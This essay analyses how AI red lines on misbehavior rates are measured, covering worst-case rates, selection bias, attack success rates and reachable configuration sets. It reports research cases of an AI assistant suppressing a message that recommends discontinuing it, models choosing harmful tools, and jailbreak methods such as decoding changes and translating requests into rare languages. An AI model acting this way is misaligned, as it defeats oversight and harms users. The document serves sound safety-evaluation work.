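# Worst-case misbehavior rates and selection bias in AI red lines

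## Red lines, propensities and measured misbehavior rates

A red line for an AI system is a limit that triggers a set response when crossed, such as a halt to deployment. Red lines can limit what people may do with a system, what the system is able to do, or how it behaves. Applying a limit on behavior requires measuring how often the system misbehaves, and that rate depends heavily on the prompt, the tools and the test settings. Testers therefore often try many setups and report the worst. Suppose a team reports that a new model misbehaved 7% of the time in the worst setup, against a red line of 5%. This result is consistent with two explanations. The model may really misbehave 7% of the time in that setup, in which case anyone who recreates the setup will find that rate. Or it may misbehave about 3% of the time in every setup, and one of the many tests produced a rate of 7% by chance.

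### What a red line limits

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign with more than 300 prominent signatories, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* also distinguishes uses from behaviors. A use is something a person does with AI, such as the kinds of video surveillance that EU law restricts. A behavior is something the system does, regardless of who asked for it. For example, an AI agent must not spy through webcams, even when spying would help with a legitimate request. The piece, written by council members, says any prohibited behavior should be "well-defined and measurable".

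A prohibition counts as a red line here when violating it requires a response. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe risk thresholds as limits that "demand specific action". The Global Call cites a drastic example, OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyberattack capability until adequate safeguards are specified.

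Prohibitions of the form "AI systems must not do X" suggest a permitted rate of zero. But language models' outputs are partly random. A single bad run in a million would cross a line set at zero, and no finite amount of testing could show that a model never crosses it. If testers are to show either that a model has crossed a limit or that it has stayed within it, the limit has to specify a rate above zero. A propensity red line, such as the invented 5% line, caps how often, or how severely, an AI system may misbehave, and crossing it triggers a set response. Such lines are still unusual. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing threshold definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

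### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Its glossary defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also distinguishes the two, listing offensive cyber skill among the capabilities that can lead to systemic risk and lawlessness among the propensities, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

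Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) built *PropensityBench* to measure a model's tendency to misbehave separately from its ability to do so. They gave the model two tools that would complete the same task, one safe and one harmful. They explicitly warned it about the consequences of the harmful tool, then made the safe tool return errors. The model could operate either tool, so its choice reflects what it would do.

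Propensities also differ formally from capabilities. In the standard model from educational testing, the probability of solving a task rises steadily with ability, so more of a capability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that both too much and too little of a propensity can do harm. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the $10, a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both do worse on average than a system with a moderate attitude to risk. They model success as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising and one falling, with a band of good values in between. A propensity red line sets a limit only at the upper end of that band.

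The distinction between capability and propensity affects how much testers can learn from a single success. If a model completes a difficult attack on a well-defended network once, testers know that it can, and the number of earlier failures hardly matters. (Easy tests are different, since a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.) One event can't establish a tendency in the same way, so picking out the most striking result among many is reasonable when testing for capability but riskier when estimating how often a model does something.

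A red line described as a limit on behavior can actually be a limit on capability. For example, the Global Call's red lines on behavior include a ban on systems "capable of replicating" themselves without authorization. The World Economic Forum's version limits conduct, since it says that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. A model that could replicate itself without authorization but never did would violate only the Global Call's red line.

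### Runs, configurations and rates

The rate in the invented report applies to a model in a particular setup, or configuration. A configuration is everything fixed before a test run except chance: the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a task), the scenario, the decoding settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words), the tools, and the scaffold (the software around the model that lets it act). The misbehavior rate of a configuration is the probability that one run in it shows the defined misbehavior.

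*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a scenario in which an AI assistant sorts workplace messages for a chief executive. One message recommends discontinuing the AI, and the misbehavior is suppressing that message. The table applies the terms to this scenario, using invented numbers.

| Unit | What it is | What it yields | In the invented report |
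|---|---|---|---|
| One run | One attempt at the task, from a fresh start | Misbehavior or none | The assistant suppresses the message or passes it on |
| One configuration | One complete setup, which the testers run many times | A share of misbehaving runs | 7 of 100 runs, or 7% |
| One test campaign | All the configurations that the testers try on one model | A list of shares, one of them the highest | 40 configurations, 4,000 runs, highest share 7% |

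Forty configurations are very few. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of each scenario, including whether the model has a stated goal, whether it faces replacement, the calendar date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning. Each feature takes between two and eight values, which gives about 7.4 million combinations per scenario. The researchers collected over 600,000 runs across 23 models and 11 scenarios, so they could not have run most combinations even once. They did not need to, because they were estimating the effect of each feature rather than the rate for each combination. Even choices that look trivial can matter. When Sehwag and colleagues gave a harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, one model's score for choosing such tools rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

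This is why a rate means little without the configuration in which it was measured. In the Singapore report, Bengio and colleagues ask evaluators to document the system version, environment, task, success criteria and procedure used to elicit the behavior. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a related criticism of benchmarks that reduce a tendency to one summary score, because that score changes with the mix of situations in the benchmark.

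In the first versions of their tests, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior and had to modify the scenarios until some appeared. They warn that a high misbehavior rate in a setup crafted to produce it has at least two explanations. The model may have a general tendency, such as self-preservation, or a sufficiently well-designed scenario may be able to manipulate it into almost anything. A misbehavior rate describes a model in one configuration, and a broader propensity has to be inferred from many such rates.

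### The quantity and the way of measuring it

Statisticians distinguish three things that are all called "the rate" in ordinary speech. The estimand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to find, defined independently of any method of estimating it. The estimator is the rule for calculating an approximation of the estimand from test results, and the estimate is the resulting number.

Suppose someone wants to know the temperature at the hottest spot in a room. That temperature is the estimand. One estimator is the highest reading from ten thermometers placed around the room, and the number it gives, say 22.5 °C, is the estimate. The estimate can be too low if no thermometer is near the hottest spot. It can also be too high, because a thermometer that errs upward is more likely to give the highest reading. If the whole room is at exactly 21 °C and the thermometers' errors follow a bell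 curve with a standard deviation of one degree, the highest of the ten readings will average about 22.5 °C. Someone who sees only the highest reading can't tell how much of it is due to error.

In its publication AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, estimates two kinds of accuracy from one set of benchmark results. ExecutiveGov describes them as performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions and performance across a broader population of similar questions. The uncertainty differs between the two. For the fixed set, chance in the model's answers is the only source of sampling error, as *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) points out in a study of coding tests. For the broader population, the selection of questions for the benchmark is also a source of sampling error.

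Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real*, show how results can mislead when researchers haven't settled the estimand, the quantity they want to estimate. On one set of science questions, the small language model Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples, but led by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hid the reversal. Li and Ni recommend deciding before the analysis whether the reported result will name the setting. If it will, each setting has its own estimand. If it will not, and the settings are interchangeable, the estimand is the average over them. By that rule, "7% in configuration 23" and "7% across configurations" describe different quantities. "7% in the worst configuration" describes a third, because it identifies the setting only by its result.

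### Sampling noise in one configuration

Even for a fixed configuration, the measured share of misbehaving runs varies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, attributes this to prediction noise, which arises because the same model gives different answers when asked the same question again. In the usual model, each configuration has a hidden rate *p*, and each run is an independent draw that results in misbehavior with probability *p*. The natural estimator of *p* is the number of misbehaving runs divided by the number of runs, *n*. Its typical error, the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

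If testers do 100 runs of a configuration whose true misbehavior rate is 2%, the expected number of failures is two. But about 13% of the time they will see none, and about 5% of the time they will see five or more, which is enough to put the model on or over a 5% line. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which is large relative to a rate of 2%. With 1,000 runs it shrinks to 0.44 points, and a measured rate of 5% becomes practically impossible. For the 7% in the invented report, the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 14%, but that interval assumes the testers picked the configuration in advance, which they did not. If all 40 configurations had a true rate of 3%, on average a little more than one of them would show seven or more failures in 100 runs.

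The model's assumption that runs are independent fails if the agent keeps a memory from one run to the next, or if the developer updates the system during the campaign. If testers switch off the randomness, as in deterministic scoring of the kind Li and Ni use, rerunning one prompt gives identical answers, so the rate in that exact configuration can only be 0% or 100%. A figure like 7% must then be an average over prompts, which is a different quantity from the rate for one prompt. Wang adds that fixing the random seed or making decoding less random is a brittle remedy, because it works only for exactly the same model.

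### Why the difference matters for a decision

Suppose that the agreed response to a crossed line is to halt deployment. If some configuration truly has a misbehavior rate of 7%, the halt prevents the harm that the line was meant to prevent. At 10,000 runs a day in that configuration, the model would misbehave about 700 times a day, while the line allows 500. If every configuration has a true rate of 3%, the model would misbehave about 300 times a day, well within the limit, and the halt would withhold a useful product because of a fluke. Halting over flukes also gives developers a reason to test less, since they can look safer by testing fewer configurations and so having fewer chances of a high reading.

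Dismissing the 7% as luck when it is real is the opposite mistake, and probably the worse one for severe misbehavior. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, puts the burden on developers to convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed. Under that rule, a developer cannot simply point out that the 7% might be chance.

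Before deciding what to do, a human supervisor could ask how many configurations the testers tried, but a fixed trigger takes that number into account only if someone writes it into the rule. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The participants disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and some thought that the more exactly a line is defined, the further it gets from the risk that motivated it. But *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, warns that without clear, measurable definitions it is easy to reinterpret a rule so that the next, more powerful model passes. If a line is defined only as "5%", a developer who wants to ship can call a measured rate of 7% noise,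 a critic can call it a violation, and both can claim to be applying the rule as written.

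## The misbehavior rate under the worst configuration as a target quantity

A red line written only as "5%" doesn't specify which misbehavior rate must stay below 5%. One candidate is the worst-case rate, the highest rate someone could produce by choosing the configuration. It differs from the highest number in a test report and from several other quantities that testers calculate from the same runs and report in the same units.

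### Definition

Let *p*(*c*) be the misbehavior rate of a configuration *c*. Let *C* be the reachable set, meaning the configurations that a named group of people or systems could bring about with a stated amount of effort. The worst-case rate *W* is

*W* = sup *p*(*c*), over all *c* in *C*.

"Sup" stands for supremum, or least upper bound, which is the smallest number that none of the rates exceeds. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, apply the same operation to the errors an image classifier makes when an adversary may alter the image slightly. If *C* is finite, the supremum is the largest rate. If *C* is infinite, there may be no largest rate. Suppose the sampling temperature (the decoding setting that controls randomness) can take any value below 1, and the misbehavior rate climbs towards 8% as the temperature approaches 1. No configuration reaches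 8%, but the supremum is 8%. In practice, computers store temperatures with limited precision and prompts have a maximum length, so *C* is finite, though enormous, and "the rate under the worst configuration" is an accurate name for the supremum.

*W* is therefore above 5% exactly when at least one configuration in *C* has a true rate above 5%. Adding configurations to *C* can raise *W* but never lower it. So two developers with identical models can truthfully report different worst-case rates if one counts only ordinary users' settings as reachable and the other includes whatever a determined attacker could set up.

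### What has to be fixed

Factors other than the configuration can also change a rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that testers can get a different harm rate from the same model by changing how they score its replies, which threat they assume or how they sample. For *W* to be one number, its definition has to fix the model version, the behavior and its severity, what counts as one run, the distribution of tasks within a configuration, and *C*.

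What counts as the model version can be unclear. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set the model to always pick the most probable next word, which should give the same answer every time. They sometimes got different answers, possibly because they had split the model across several graphics cards and used a low-precision number format. A careful definition either specifies the hardware and number format or treats their effects as random variation.

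The measured worst-case rate can depend heavily on how the misbehavior is defined. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that scoring choices changed the results more than the choice of prompts did. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic to try to keep models from refusing. This worked 96.0% of the time if success meant a reply with no stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% of the time if it meant a specific and convincing answer. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English. Some of the gap may be grading error, but failing to refuse and giving real help are also different behaviors, with different worst-case rates.

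A run could be one reply, one action by an agent, or one whole task. If an agent has a 1% chance of misbehaving at each step, independently, then its rate is 1% per step and 39.5% per 50-step task. Whether this agent crosses a 5% red line depends on which unit counts as a run.

The distribution of tasks matters because a configuration usually covers many of them. A system prompt for an office assistant applies to sorting messages, booking travel and drafting contracts, and *p*(*c*) is an average over the mix of tasks the definition specifies. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Wei-Jung Huang (2026) makes this point about coding tests. A success rate that weights every task equally is a different estimand from one that weights every software repository equally, even when both come from the same runs.

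Finally, the definition has to specify which configurations *C* includes, which can change the answer a great deal because rates differ so much between configurations. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models called directly with the same models inside a "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a job among several calls and merges the results. On one benchmark, the share of safe responses was between 1 and 38 percentage points lower inside the scaffold, depending on the model. Leaving that scaffold out of *C* would therefore matter little for some models and a great deal for others.

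### Why the quantity exists without a search

Once a definition fixes these things, every *p*(*c*) is a number between 0 and 1. Any non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, so *W* exists and is unique. Even a model that nobody has tested has a worst-case rate, and testing changes only what people know about it. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article on methods in sociology, urges researchers to state their target "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model", and *W* meets that standard.

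The highest measured rate exists only once someone runs tests, and it depends on how many configurations they try and how often they run each one. So it is fair to criticize an estimate of 7% because it came from picking the worst of 40 configurations, but that criticism gives no reason to think the worst-case rate itself is an artifact.

The misbehavior rate under the worst configuration can be very hard to find. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) examined ordinary task performance across different phrasings of the same request. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was 45.48%, and worst-case performance was as low as 9.38%. The researchers found no easy way to identify the worst phrasing, either with or without using the model itself.

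### Six quantities in one example

Suppose *C* contains 1,000 configurations. The true misbehavior rate is 1% in 900 of them, 3% in 90, 6% in nine and 10% in one. The testers don't know these rates. They pick 40 configurations at random, run each one 100 times, and report the highest observed misbehavior rate, which is 7%. The configuration that the search returned, denoted *ĉ*, has a true rate of 3%.

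| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rate | sup *p*(*c*) over *C* | 10% |
| Average rate | Σ *q*(*c*)*p*(*c*), with equal weights *q*(*c*) | 1.2% |
| 99% quantile | smallest *u* such that *p*(*c*) ≤ *u* for at least 99% of *C* | 3% |
| True rate of the configuration found | *p*(*ĉ*) | 3% |
| Expected true rate of what the search returns | E[*p*(*ĉ*)] for a budget *B* of 4,000 runs | about 3.4% |
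| At-least-once rate | 1 − (1 − *p*(*c*))^*K*, here for a 1% configuration and *K* = 100 | 63% |

If the red line is 5%, the model passes on four of these six quantities and fails on two, and none of them equals the reported 7%.

An average misbehavior rate requires a weight for each configuration, while the worst-case rate does not. Averages are common in research on misbehavior. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), for example, defines its main rates as averages over prompt variants, with every variant weighted equally. Pooling all the responses can give a different result, because it gives more weight to variants in which the model more often settles on one of the actions under study. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends that a developer who will build one fixed prompt template into a product look at the maximum performance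 across templates, and that a developer reporting on a new model give the average. The choice is similar for misbehavior, except that the person who picks the template may want the model to misbehave.

Robey and colleagues developed the high quantile as a compromise because a few rare perturbations can dominate a worst case. They choose a small share ρ of the possibilities to ignore and take the lowest bound that holds for the rest. Raising ρ never raises the bound. In the example, ignoring 1% of configurations gives a bound of 3%, and ignoring 0.1% gives 6%, which is above the red line. If *C* is infinite, the quantile can be lower than the supremum even at ρ = 0, because it excludes any set of configurations that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Ignoring rare configurations is fine if configurations arise at random, but an attacker who knows about the configuration with the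 10% misbehavior rate will use it every time, however rare it is.

Once the search is over, the true rate of the configuration found, *p*(*ĉ*), is a fixed number that cannot exceed *W*, because *ĉ* is in *C*. The measured rate can exceed *W*. For example, it can be 7% even when every configuration in *C* has a true rate of 3%.

The expected true rate of what a search returns is the average of *p*(*ĉ*) over the configurations the testers might have tried and the runs that might have failed. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a target of this kind for prompt tuning, as the expected performance on new data of whatever a tuner with budget *B* returns. In the example, the expected true rate is about 3.4%. Even if the testers could measure true rates without error, it would be only about 4.1%, because 40 random configurations include the worst one just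 4% of the time. With a large enough budget, spread over all of *C*, it would approach 10%. Because it depends on the search, this rate is useful for describing a testing procedure but is a poor basis for a red line, since a developer could lower it by searching less well.

### Mistaking "at least once" for a rate

The at-least-once rate is the probability that at least one of *K* runs misbehaves. If the runs are independent and each has rate *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, even though the model is no more likely to misbehave on any one attempt. Both rates are percentages, and researchers who study jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests) often call both "attack success rate".

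Chouldechova and colleagues treat attack success rates as estimates and ask what quantity each one estimates. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Even if both figures were perfectly accurate, comparing them would be little help in deciding which treatment is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main case is a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that changes only the decoding settings. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for GCG, an established method that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps per harmful request and then generated one reply with the final string. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight replies at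 each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge model decided whether it succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues found that picking the reply with the scoring model instead of the judge lowered the success rate only modestly. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies succeeded, while the 0.31 is the share for which a single reply succeeded. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

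The worst-case rate and the at-least-once rate differ in where the maximum is taken. Let *Y*(*c*) be 1 if a run in configuration *c* misbehaves and 0 otherwise. For a finite *C*, the worst-case rate is the largest of the probabilities, max P(*Y*(*c*) = 1). With one run in each configuration, the at-least-once rate is the probability that at least one run misbehaves, P(max *Y*(*c*) = 1). This is never smaller than the worst-case rate and can be far larger. One run in each of the 1,000 invented configurations would produce at least one failure more than 99.99% of the time, though no configuration fails in more than 10% of runs. Chouldechova and colleagues note that papers call both forms attack success rates, and that "Top-1" refers to one form in some papers and the other form in others.

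To find out how much the decoding settings themselves mattered, they repeated the 2023 experiment with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 replies per request in every setting and adding two higher temperatures. For the 13B chat model, the one-shot rate (the success rate of a single reply) stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings allowed more randomness. Taking 0.89 as the success rate under the worst decoding setting would therefore have overstated it by a factor of about four. The one-shot rate of the smaller 7B chat model did climb noticeably with temperature, so for that model the choice of setting seems to have had a real effect of its own.

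The best-of-49 rate can rise while the one-shot rate stays flat if successes are spread across more requests. At low temperatures, most requests either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Higher temperatures lowered the success probability of many requests but raised others slightly above zero, and the average barely changed. As an exaggerated example, if 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do, the one-shot rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 20%. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is more than 99.99%.

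Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, but a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues later found a similar result at an ordinary temperature. Llama 2 produced no successes on 50 plain requests with one reply per request. With 100 replies per request, it had at least one success for 100% of them if any reply without a refusal phrase counted, and for 50% under the stricter standard.

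Ordinary performance scores show the same effect. Huang reports that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds adds 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points to the score on one agent benchmark.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and real attempts often don't. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks using hidden instructions got past Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The observed rate grows more slowly, as one would expect if some targets are easy to attack and others hardly ever fail. Inverting the formula therefore can't reliably convert an at-least-once rate into a per-run rate.

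The at-least-once rate is still useful when an attacker can retry freely and needs to succeed only once, because it then reflects the risk better than the per-run rate does. But a red line on it has to state *K*, the number of runs. A 5% limit on the chance of any misbehavior in 100 independent runs allows a per-run rate of about 0.05%, so it is about a hundred times stricter than a 5% limit per run.

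### Hard cases

Suppose two configurations tie for worst, both at 10%. There is then no single worst configuration, but the worst-case rate, *W*, is still 10%. Which of the two a search finds doesn't matter for applying the red line, but it does matter for repairs, because retraining the model to be safe in only that one leaves *W* at 10%. Fixing one of a thousand nearly tied configurations would likewise lower *W* little, if at all.

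A configuration that is dangerous on only one task is a harder case, and it seems to be a common one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew three responses for each pairing of a prompt with a model and saw no failures in 81.7% of the pairs. The overall failure rate was about 14.4%, so the remaining pairs failed in nearly four out of five responses. If a configuration misbehaves 60% of the time on one of 20 equally common tasks and never on the others, its overall rate is 3%, and it passes a 5% line.

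Whether that verdict is right depends on who picks the task. Suppose there are two configurations and two equally common tasks. Configuration A misbehaves in 30% of runs on the first task and never on the second. Configuration B never misbehaves on the first task and misbehaves in 10% of runs on the second. Their average rates are 15% and 5%, so *W* is 15%, which is the most someone can get by choosing a configuration before seeing the task. Someone who sees each task before choosing will use A for the first and B for the second, and will get 20% on average. Robey and colleagues define adversarial risk this way, with the supremum inside the average over tasks. Someone who can also choose the task will get 30%. The definition of *W* can cover all three cases, provided that it correctly describes what the person can choose. If the named group can choose a rule that matches setups to tasks,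 each rule counts as one configuration and *W* is 20%. If the group can choose the task, the task belongs in the configuration and *W* is 30%.

The last case is a configuration that fails once in a million runs. If no other configuration is worse, *W* is 0.0001%, far below a line of 5%. *W* is still well defined, but a low rate can produce many failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. At one failure per million, a billion runs would produce about a thousand failures. For a behavior where a single failure could be a catastrophe, a line of 5% is too high. Either the permitted rate must be far lower or the line must limit the chance of any failure over the whole deployment. Jones and colleagues call that chance the aggregate risk, and calculate it as one minus the product of every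 query's chance of not producing the behavior. It can therefore be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce the behavior.

Measuring such rates by brute force would take millions of runs, but other methods need fewer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare behavior, such as an absurdly long response, through a series of milder versions, each about a tenth as likely as the one before, so six steps reach one in a million. However, this probability is over prompts drawn from a chosen distribution, so it is an average rate.

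Two models can have the same average misbehavior rate, one in a million, but very different worst-case rates. The first misbehaves in a millionth of its runs under every configuration, so its worst-case rate is also one in a million. The second misbehaves in every run under one configuration out of a million and never under the rest, so its worst-case rate is 100%. Anyone who learns which configuration that is can make the second model misbehave whenever they like.

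## Which configurations count as reachable

A configuration counts towards the worst-case rate only if it is in the reachable set, *C*. Including a string of characters that nobody will ever type could block a model over a failure that never happens, but leaving out an ordinary office task would be reckless. The worst-case rate would reveal almost nothing about a model if *C* included every possible configuration, even though this would avoid the need to draw a boundary.

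### If every prompt counts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behavior that a language model has a non-zero chance of showing. They score text from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treat the unprompted model as a mixture of two sources of text:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

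*P*₋ is an ill-behaved source, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of *P*₋. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, however small, and that, for any prompt, text from *P*₋ has an average score of at most γ, which is negative. It also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable. However much text *P*₋ has already produced, its next sentence must be more probable under *P*₋ than under *P*₊, and the logarithm of the ratio must average more than β.

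The proof builds a prompt out of sentences drawn from *P*₋. In such a mixture, the prompt works as evidence about which source is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, each added sentence multiplies the odds in favor of *P*₋ by a factor of roughly e^β. For any ε above zero, a prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences can therefore push the average score of the next sentence below γ + ε.

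Scoring every misbehaving reply −1 and every other reply +1 converts this into a misbehavior rate. If *P*₋ always misbehaves, γ is −1, and a long enough prompt brings the rate arbitrarily close to 100%. If *P*₋ misbehaves only 90% of the time, the theorem guarantees a rate of only about 90%.

If *C* contains all prompts, every model that meets the assumptions and has a *P*₋ that always misbehaves has a worst-case rate of essentially 100%. Models with an α of one in a thousand and one in a trillion would both cross a 5% line, and a 50% line too. The model with the smaller α needs a longer prompt, but not by much, because the length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If β is 5, making α a billion times smaller adds about four sentences to the guaranteed prompt.

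A model's maximum prompt length gives little protection if a few sentences are enough to cause bad behavior. For two behaviors in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, those values give prompt lengths of about one to seven sentences. Their fitted values for Llama 2 13B chat predicted a turn to bad behavior at around three sentences, close to what they observed.

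The assumptions may not hold for every behavior. Non-zero probability is nearly automatic, because a standard language model without hard exclusions gives every permitted finite sequence some positive probability, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) note in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that alignment training doesn't change this if it only reweights probabilities, since outputs that were possible before remain possible at lower probability. Distinguishability is harder to satisfy, because if a rare slip doesn't belong to any recognizable kind of text, there is no such kind for a prompt to steer the model toward. Wolf and colleagues also could not extract *P*₋ from a real model, so they used as a stand-in a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. The theorem doesn't prove that any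 particular model will fail, but it is a good reason not to set a red line on the worst case over all prompts.

### Restricting the set by who acts

One way to shrink *C* is to specify who sets up the configuration. An ordinary user of a chat product can write messages and attach files, but usually has to accept the product's system prompt, tools and scaffold. A company that builds a product on the model chooses all three. An attacker deliberately looks for failures, sometimes with no more access than an ordinary user, and may hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Sometimes nobody chooses the configuration, as when a tool returns errors or another AI agent sends a misleading message.

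These sets overlap, but an attacker's set may not contain all the others. Someone attacking through a chat window can't give the model new tools, while a careless company can, so the worst-case rate for attackers could be lower than the rate for deploying companies. But an attacker can often open a developer account and then set everything a deploying company can. A red line that covers "users" should specify whether it includes people with such accounts.

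The definition of "reachable" needs a limit on effort as well as a named group, because naming a group restricts what its members can change but not how much they can change it. For example, anyone who can type several sentences of their choice into a chat window could in principle enter the kind of prompt in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

### Restricting the set by effort

Prompt length is one measure of effort, and it is easy to check. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) use it in *What's the Magic Word?*, which borrows the term "reachable set" from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how to steer systems. Their reachable set contains the outputs that some prompt can produce, whereas *C* contains configurations. They tried to make three language models produce a chosen next token using prompts of up to ten tokens (words or fragments of words). The 75 tokens that a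 model originally rated most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. With four tokens or fewer, they could make even some of the least likely tokens the most likely. *GenCtrl* (2026) gives algorithms that estimate reachable sets of outputs by sampling, with error bounds that hold with high probability.

Bhargava and colleagues studied models that are small by current standards, and making a model produce one token is much easier than making it carry out a harmful plan. But their result shows that a short prompt can have a large effect, and that an output with a low initial probability can still be reachable. Wahi similarly points out that a single line of instructions can change a model's behavior substantially, while a long addition may do little. Capping prompt length is therefore a poor substitute for capping queries, money or skill.

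Finding a prompt can also take far more effort than typing it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Anyone could type any of them in under a minute, but nobody could find a particular harmful one by guessing. Wahi distinguishes what a method could in principle produce from what a search can reliably discover, and a definition of *C* needs the same distinction. *C* is again close to the set of all prompts if "could bring about" means only "could type", but it is much smaller if the effort of finding the prompt counts too. In that case, *C* grows when someone publishes a prompt that was hard to find.

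Once someone publishes an attack, others can reproduce it by copying and pasting. The set of reachable configurations can therefore grow while the model stays the same, and a model can cross a red line months after passing its tests. For a widely available model, it makes sense to set the effort limit at the amount of effort the most capable likely attacker would make, since everyone else may soon be able to copy the result.

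### The worst of *n* draws

A definition can also restrict the set by naming a reference distribution, a source of configurations such as real customer requests, instead of listing what is reachable. The worst case is then the worst of *n* draws from that distribution. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method is meant to estimate how bad that would be for an *n* much larger than testers can test directly.

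Jones and colleagues start with the elicitation probability of a query, meaning the probability that one output sampled in response to it shows the behavior. If the query is the only thing that varies, this is the misbehavior rate of a configuration. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. They forecast it with the threshold that only one query in *n* exceeds, which is the high quantile that leaves out a share 1/*n* of the distribution. The method has five steps:

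1. Draw *m* test queries from the reference distribution and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which increases with *p* and spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the highest, the share of queries scoring at least that much is 1/*m*, for the next it is 2/*m*, and so on.
4. Call this share *S* and fit a straight line to its logarithm, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
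5. Set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Then convert it back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

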